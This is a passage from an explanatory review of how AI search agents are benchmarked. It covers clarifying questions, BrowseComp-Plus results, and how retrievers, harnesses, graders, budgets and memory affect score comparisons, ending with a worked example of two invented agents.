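| All the distinguishing facts, given at the start | 67.9% |

GPT-5 did worse when it could both search and ask questions than when it could only ask. None of the other seven models gained from having both options. A likely reason is that they searched when they should have asked. Requiring GPT-5 to ask at least eight questions before answering raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%, so it could ask useful questions but seldom did so unless required.

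The test exaggerates the harm of guessing, though, because the right answer is always the less famous candidate. In ordinary use, someone whose description fits both a famous film and an obscure one probably means the famous one. An agent that always guessed the famous film would score zero on this test, even though its guesses would frustrate relatively few users.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested newer models on 211 multi-step questions, mainly in Chinese. Each question has one to three steps at which the request could refer to several things, omits a version or a ranking criterion, or contains a false detail. The best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8%, compared with 81.0% when the team removed the ambiguity.

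On a shared set of ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed without much searching and 51.9% for those that searched heavily before guessing. Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already seen several candidates but fails to ask the user which one is right. Another possible explanation is that agents search more on the harder steps.

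The benefit of asking is probably smaller with real people. The simulated user always had a clue written to resolve the ambiguity, whereas a real user might misunderstand the question or not know the answer. The agents also chose when to ask, so they may have asked at steps that were easier to resolve.

Warning the agents that a request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. They became much better at noticing ambiguity, but their final answers improved less. Knowing when to ask seems to be a separate skill from asking well. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about one question per 14 tasks, but nearly 95% of its questions were good.

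Each question interrupts the user, so asking more isn't always better. Suppose a report based on a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes one minute. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong is above 5%. For a quick lookup that the user can correct in a few seconds, the agent should usually guess. A fair test therefore needs some requests that require no clarification, and it should count unnecessary questions as errors, as Tao and colleagues do in their measure of how well agents detect ambiguity.

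Asking questions can also help when the user is looking for a specific thing but can't name it. *DETOUR* (2026) introduces a tip-of-the-tongue test in which the agent can question a simulated "Memory Agent". Someone trying to identify a film may remember more about it than they wrote in their first message, and one more detail could save the agent a lot of searching.

### Scoring research with no single answer

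Clarifying questions are less useful in exploratory search, where the user may not know what they want. Someone new to classical music can't say whether they prefer Romantic or Baroque music, so an agent would do better to suggest a few contrasting pieces and see which ones they like.

Since open-ended research has no single right answer, benchmark makers usually write down what a good report should contain. *DeepResearch Bench*, one of the three benchmarks that Wen and colleagues adapted, has 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. It scores each report against a reference report, using criteria adapted to the task, and checks the citations separately. Scoring reports this way is reasonable if the request tells the agent what the user wants, but if the request is vague, the criteria reflect one person's intention and may penalise a report that another user would have preferred.

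In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents' clarifying questions on the same tasks. Many of the requests were so detailed that they left little to ask, so the researchers shortened the requests by 10–90% and kept the original reports as targets. The agent could ask questions in up to five rounds, and a simulated user with access to the target report answered them.

Across seven models, asking questions brought the reports closer to the targets by an average of 6.39 points out of 100. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the replies came from a model that had access to the target. Even so, 19.9% of the reports moved further from the target. Asking questions also raised the cost of a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $0.99 to $2.22.

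Feng and colleagues acknowledge that each target is only one of several reasonable reports. An agent that asked nothing and wrote an equally good report with a different emphasis would score lower. Their measure can show whether an agent follows guidance, but not which report would be more useful to someone still deciding what to look into.

Part of the value of exploratory search is what the user learns. A report might convince someone that they have been asking the wrong question. That could be the most useful thing it does for them, but it would earn no credit if the report were graded against a list of required points. To measure this learning, researchers would have to study people over several requests, perhaps by testing their knowledge before and after or by checking whether their later questions improve.

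A one-shot benchmark ends with the first answer, so it leaves out what users do afterwards. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied how people used two research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. About half the users of the report-writing tool went back to an earlier report. Some users resubmitted almost the same request with an added instruction about format or language, apparently because they realised what they wanted only after seeing the first result.

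### What people and agents search for

Papers that introduce benchmarks of vague requests, including Needle in the Web, often justify them as more realistic than exact lookups. Judging by logs of real use, people do make vague requests, but most of these look very different from masked questions.

The largest log, described in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), covers 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on such agents, in the second half of 2025. The team grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which contained a single query. A language model labelled a sample of the sessions with two to ten queries, classing 88.6% as fact-seeking, 7.4% as requiring reasoning and 4.0% as how-to searches.

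The log contains only the agents' queries, not what the users asked for, so its fact-seeking sessions don't necessarily favour tests with short factual answers. An agent writing an open-ended report on electric cars may look up battery prices and sales figures, and its session would probably count as fact-seeking, as would a session spent on a BrowseComp question.

It is also unclear how many of the requests came from people who wanted an answer. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, and 17% arrived in a single week. Researchers training or testing agents in bulk could produce that pattern.

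Ning and colleagues checked whether agents working on benchmarks dominated the log. They compared a million queries with the questions in four benchmarks and found that fewer than 0.4% of the queries resembled a question. The four benchmarks did not include BrowseComp, and the check would miss many queries from benchmark runs because an agent's queries often look nothing like the question it is working on. For example, "Joey Hess caving" has little in common with a long question about a developer's first computer.

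Haddad and colleagues have better evidence of how people write requests, because their logs contain what users typed. They collected 258,935 requests between February and August 2025 and had a language model label 30,000 of them. More than half were broad explorations of a topic, such as "GLP-1 and diabetes". Users most often wrote in keywords, and fewer than half of the requests stated any constraint, such as a research method or a date range. These users mostly wanted scientific papers, so other people's requests may differ.

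Some users described a concept without using its technical name. One example is "why some language models behave unpredictably when trained further", where a specialist might have typed "BERT fine-tuning instability". This request resembles a masked question, but it has no single right answer.

Real requests are often vague, usually because they are short and broad. A user who types "GLP-1 and diabetes" names the subject but not what they want to know about it. A BrowseComp question, by contrast, leaves out the name but specifies exactly which fact is wanted. An agent could be very good at answering BrowseComp questions and still give the user the wrong report when a request is short and broad.

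Starting from real requests doesn't completely solve the problem. *DRACO* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on requests that people made to Perplexity's research agent, but it filters and augments them, partly so that the answers can be graded objectively. If the additions include details that the users left out, the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent notices that those details are missing. Keeping the original wording and letting the agent ask questions would preserve that part of the task, though someone would still have to answer them.

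## What a difference in scores says about two agents

A higher score is good evidence of better searching only if little else differs between the two agents. Ideally, they answer the same questions, search the same documents with the same retriever, have the same tools and limits, and are scored by the same grader. Published comparisons rarely meet all these conditions. Even when they do, the higher-scoring agent may have recalled more from its training or read its search results more carefully.

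### What BrowseComp-Plus holds fixed

BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed-corpus test that Chen and colleagues built from 830 of BrowseComp's questions, lets every agent search the same 100,195 documents with the same retriever. The team left out 436 questions, including 124 for which o3, the model that gathered the evidence, supplied nothing usable, and 137 for which the team couldn't download one or more of the pages o3 cited.

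One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including an assistant professor in West Bengal and someone with a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread". The evidence documents are the publication and the profiles of two of its authors. When o3's pages didn't support every clue in a question, the students who checked them searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

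The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer. It also has about 76 misleading documents, which the team took from Google results for parts of the question. For instance, a query about assistant professors in West Bengal would mostly return pages about people unrelated to the publication. These pages are good distractors because they match part of the question.

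### The whole question as one query

Chen and colleagues first tested the retrievers without an agent, using each full masked question as the query. The table shows the average share of a question's evidence documents that appeared among the top results.

| Retriever | Top 5 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Jina-ColBERT-v2 | 5.7% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 6.2% | 26.5% | 59.7% |
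| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 71.8% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2% | 43.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

BM25, the only lexical retriever of the six, scores 1.2%, which means its top five results contain about one useful document for every 14 questions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best dense retriever, finds nearly one per question.

Agents find much more of the evidence than a single search for the full question does, because they write their own queries. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and saw five results each time, so it saw at most 116 documents. These included 61.7% of the evidence, whereas the top 100 results for the full question included 4.7%. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5 found 79.0% of the evidence, compared with 47.7% for the full question. Good queries therefore help with either retriever, but they help more when the retriever is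 weak.

### Handing over the evidence

The next table shows how accurately some of the models answered under different conditions. In the last column, the model received all the evidence documents with the question and did not have to search.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
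| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Replacing BM25 with the better, dense retriever raised every score, but by different amounts. GPT-5 gained 14 points and GPT-4.1 gained 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.5 points ahead of GPT-4.1 with BM25 but 6.8 points behind it with the dense retriever, so a test with only one retriever could have put either model ahead.

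GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6% to 93.5% when it was given the right pages, which shows that most of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. The model and the questions were the same in both tests, so GPT-4.1 could evidently combine the clues and work out the answer once it had those pages. Annotators reviewed the 6.5% it still got wrong and attributed these errors to its reasoning rather than to missing evidence.

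"Finding" covers more than retrieval here, though, because supplying the evidence also removes the misleading pages and the need to decide which results to trust and when to stop. The score is also high partly because Chen and colleagues had dropped questions for which they couldn't assemble enough evidence.

These tests don't show how much of the difficulty comes from masking, because the main experiments never restore the names in the questions. If GPT-4.1 with BM25 scored 80% with the names restored, masking would explain most of its failures, but if it scored 20%, the pages would probably be hard to find even by name.

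The extra columns also help explain the gaps between models. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 35 points with the dense retriever, but it was 22 points ahead without search. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 may have seen BrowseComp questions in training. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points with search but by only 10 with the evidence supplied. Chen and colleagues found that the evidence for 50 questions, which account for 6 of those 10 points, didn't fit into Qwen3-32B's context window. The model scored low with search because it made fewer than one search per question on average.

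### Searching in a parallel world

In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real people and companies, such as footballers and car makers. Each question comes with a set of facts that together determine the answer. Because these facts are invented, an agent can't remember them.

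A language model also simulates the search engine. At least one of the four results states the answer when a query asks for a single fact, such as one player's goals in one season, but the results contain only vague commentary when a query asks for several things at once, such as which of two players scored more.

The agents were tested in three settings. In the first, the model is given the facts and only has to combine them. In the second, guided search, it has to collect the facts itself, but its instructions explain how to write queries that this search engine will answer. In the third, full search, it gets no such advice. The guided search scores in the table are from runs that used the shorter of two sets of instructions.

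| Model | Facts supplied | Guided search | Full search | Searches per question (full search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 10.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 67.2% | 34.3% | 25.4% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.1% | 15.8% | 15.4% | 1.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% | 3.9 |

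The drop in score from supplied facts to guided search shows how much an agent loses when it has to work out which facts it needs, collect them and decide when it has enough. The further drop in full search shows how much the advice on queries helped. Tongyi DeepResearch lost 64 points in guided search and another 12 in full search, so better queries alone would not have fixed most of its failures.

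Qwen3-32B was the best model at combining facts but scored less than half as much as MindWatcher in full search. It collected 12.3% of the facts it needed, while MindWatcher collected 34.9%. The full-search score alone might make Qwen3-32B look like the weaker reasoner, but its main problem was that it stopped searching too soon.

The engine's rule against combined queries makes these results harder to apply to ordinary search. The agent in *WebSailor* found Joey Hess by combining the solar-powered fridge and "hole in the map" in one query, for which this engine would probably have returned noise. One small agent collected only 0.7% of the facts but still got 5.5% of the questions right, so some answers can also be guessed. But the questions start from real names, so the low scores show that an agent can struggle to gather many facts even when masking isn't the main obstacle.

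### More searching and better answers

Liu and Zhu's comparison of six agents on BrowseComp-Plus suggests that an agent that searches more does not necessarily score higher. The last column shows the share of the documents containing the answer that each agent retrieved, on average.

| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Answer documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |
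| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |

Across the six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of evidence found in the first 25 searches, but at only 0.16 with the amount of text in the context window. Agents that took more turns to search tended to score lower. Six agents are too few for precise correlations, but Liu and Zhu found the same pattern when they compared agents on the same question. On questions where the agents disagreed, those that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average.

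Searching less would not necessarily help. Agents probably search longer because they haven't found anything, and incorrect runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones. But most of the extra searches were wasted, since between 77.5% and 93.6% of all searches added no new evidence. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping every run after 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each agent's accuracy, if the answers stayed the same.

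In the parallel world, agents often stopped too early. They could look up each missing fact with a simple query, so another search was usually worth trying. An agent stuck on a BrowseComp question, by contrast, often has no good lead, and rewording the same query won't give it one.

Liu and Zhu also sorted wrong answers by whether the agent had retrieved any document containing the answer. Kimi K2.6 had retrieved at least one in 52% of its failures, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had retrieved none in most of its failures. The two agents' scores are almost the same, but Kimi would benefit more from using its search results better, and DeepSeek would benefit more from writing better queries.

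Two agents can also make about as many searches as each other and get different results. One question asked for a state bird and gave clues about the capital's fifth-tallest building, population growth and a border with a region of another country. GLM 5.1, which made 38 searches, settled on Uttarakhand in India, forced the other clues to fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi, which made 37, went through American states until it reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird.

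GLM was right on 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi was right on 68 that GLM got wrong, so Kimi's approach wasn't better in general. If the two agents were equally good, these 177 disagreements would split about evenly, and the counts would differ by more than 26 only about one time in 20. They differ by 41, so GLM's lead is probably real. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek is only five questions and could easily be luck.

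### The same model with different tools

Changing the software around a model can affect an agent's score as much as changing the model. This software, often called a harness, carries out the model's searches and controls how much of each result the model sees. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-Plus with three harnesses and the same index of passages. The model scored 84.7% with a harness based on Tongyi DeepResearch, 91.4% with OpenResearcher and 94.9% with their own harness, CORE.

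The Tongyi harness showed the opening of each passage it retrieved, and each search returned about 26,000 tokens on average. CORE first retrieves 300 passages, then uses a second model to rank them and pick out the part of each that best fits the query. Its searches returned about 3,400 tokens each on average, which left more room for searching. CORE also lets the model read more of a promising document and leaves out text the model has already seen.

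Tests on the older Tongyi DeepResearch model show how much these features contribute. It scored 4.6% with no tools, 62.6% with basic retrieval, 70.8% when CORE picked out the relevant text, and 80.1% with all features on. Liu and Zhu had measured 52.2% for the same model on the same questions. Their harness rejected about one in nine of the model's searches because of a formatting mismatch, and they used a different retriever and grader. The 28-point difference between their score and the 80.1% therefore has several causes, all outside the model.

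Some agents don't use a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the files directly with command-line tools, which can find exact words and combine several conditions. Its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 69.0% when it used the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The tools helped mostly after the agent had found a useful document. On 142 of the 176 questions that only the command-line version got right, the retriever version had retrieved at least one document containing the answer.

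This method depends heavily on a small collection. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the team doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, and it was only 37.5% with 400,000. Tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 122.4. An agent that leads on a small collection might therefore fall behind on a large one.

Access to whole pages also affects scores. In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each document. When they let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points, probably because it opened about one document for every four questions.

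Ways of handling a full context window have less predictable effects. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried five on the same 100 questions, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 77% but did not rise steadily with more trimming. Vuong and colleagues note that replacing old search results with placeholders helps only some combinations of agent and retriever, as the title of *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) suggests. The best method also added far fewer points on LoHoSearch than on BrowseComp.

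### Budgets and costs

More reasoning effort can reverse the order of two models. Using the same dense retriever for both, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 34.6% at high effort, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 24.9% at low effort. The larger model scored higher at every effort level when both used the same one. A comparison should therefore state the settings and preferably include several.

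A comparison of scores should also state how many tries each agent had. An agent that picks the best of 16 answers uses 16 times as much computation as one that answers once, and may be no better at any single search.

Agents with different budgets can be compared by cost per correct answer, which is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of correct answers. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) uses a version that counts each token the model writes as 1, each token it reads as 0.25 and each search as 500. It also records whether a failed run gave a wrong answer, declined to answer or ran out of its budget.

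Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1,440 on BrowseComp-Plus with the retriever, or about $2.51 per correct answer, and $1,016 with command-line tools, or about $1.53 per correct answer. With similar tools, GPT-5.4 nano scored 62.9% for $93, or about 18 cents per correct answer. For someone who can check the answers, the cheaper model may be the better choice despite its lower score.

### Graders and mixed settings

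Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* originally used GPT-4.1 to grade answers. Tevatron now prefers Qwen3-32B, an open model, because GPT-4.1 may not remain available. Tevatron lists one entry, which appears to be GPT-5 with the dense retriever, at both 71.69% and 70.12%, depending on the grader. The 1.6-point difference, about 13 questions, wouldn't affect a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, but it could easily change the order of two agents with nearly equal scores.

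Researchers continue to use different graders. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) follows the current official rules and uses Qwen3-32B, while Vuong and colleagues used GPT-5.5.

Even scores in the same paper may not be comparable. *QRAE* (2026) tests a way of shortening search results on three agents. One gets five BM25 results of up to 512 tokens, another gets ten BM25 results of up to 256 tokens, and the third gets ten dense results of at most 180 characters. The scores can show how the method affects each agent, but they are little evidence of which agent is best. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) examines whether BM25 is good enough for strong models. Its own agent has separate tools for searching and reading, while the agents it is compared with have only a search tool, so a difference in scores could come from the tools rather than the retriever. *Jais 3* (2026), a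 report on an Arabic-centred model, cautions that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because the models ran in different harnesses.

### BrowseComp-Plus in late 2026

GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 94.9%, missing only about 42 questions. That is higher than the 93.5% GPT-4.1 scored when it had the evidence, so GPT-4.1's score wasn't an upper limit for stronger models. The benchmark can no longer separate the best agents by much, but it is still useful for comparing retrievers and smaller models.

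Larger collections leave more room for improvement. With the same harness, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on the Wikipedia-based version of BrowseComp, which has about 6 million documents, and 68.4% on 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions whose evidence also appears among ClimbMix's 553 million documents. The questions differ as well as the collections, so these scores don't measure the effect of size alone. CORE led OpenResearcher by 8.6 points on the Wikipedia collection and 12.3 points on ClimbMix, compared with 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, so the choice of harness may matter even more when there is more to search.

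### Two invented agents

Suppose two agents use the same retriever, tools and grader, and each answers 200 exact lookups and 200 masked questions on other subjects. Agent A does better on the exact lookups and Agent B does better on the masked questions. The first two rows of the table show what a benchmark would normally report, and the rest show additional measurements.

| Measurement | Agent A | Agent B |
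|---|---|---|
| Exact lookups, with search | 94% | 88% |
| Masked questions, with search | 48% | 61% |
| Masked questions, no tools | 6% | 31% |
| Masked questions, evidence supplied | 95% | 94% |
| Masked questions with names restored, with search | 90% | 92% |
| Cost per correct answer, exact lookups | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Cost per correct answer, masked questions | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The first two rows suggest that B is better at planning a difficult search. The evidence-supplied scores rule out one other explanation, that A has trouble reading what it finds. If A had scored only 60% when given the evidence, better searching could not have helped it much.

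The closed-book scores suggest that memory explains most of B's lead. Suppose that 70 of the 200 masked questions can be answered without tools by at least one of the agents. With search, B gets 66 of these right and A gets 43. On the other 130 questions, B gets 56 right and A gets 53. B's total lead is 26 questions, but 23 of those come from the first group, and the agents are about equally good on the rest.

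B might still have an advantage on those 130 questions if it recognised some of the hidden names without knowing the final answers. The matched versions, which restore the names, test for this. A answers 114 of them correctly and B answers 116, so masking reduces A's correct answers by 61 and B's by 60. B therefore shows no sign of being better at working from descriptions. The high scores with names also show that the retriever can find the pages. If both agents had stayed near 50%, the problem would have been obscure or badly indexed pages rather than the masking.

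Answering from memory could explain both B's lead on masked questions and its weaker result on exact lookups. Suppose the logs show that B answered 40 of the 200 lookups without searching and got 16 of them wrong. When it did search, it got 152 of 160 right, or 95%, which is about the same as A. In that case, B has memorized more than A but relies on memory too often. Rousseau and colleagues found that real agents answered many HotpotQA questions from memory even when every document they received was false.

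B is also more expensive. Its 122 correct answers on the masked questions cost $183, while A's 96 cost $48, so each of the 26 extra answers cost about $5.20. That price may be worth paying for questions on well-documented subjects. For recent events or a company's private files, B's memory would help little, and A would probably find about as much for much less money.

The same reversal could have a different explanation if the other measurements came out differently. Suppose both agents scored 6% without tools and about 95% with the evidence supplied, and did equally well with the names restored. B's 13-point lead on the masked questions would then be good evidence that it is better at searching from descriptions.
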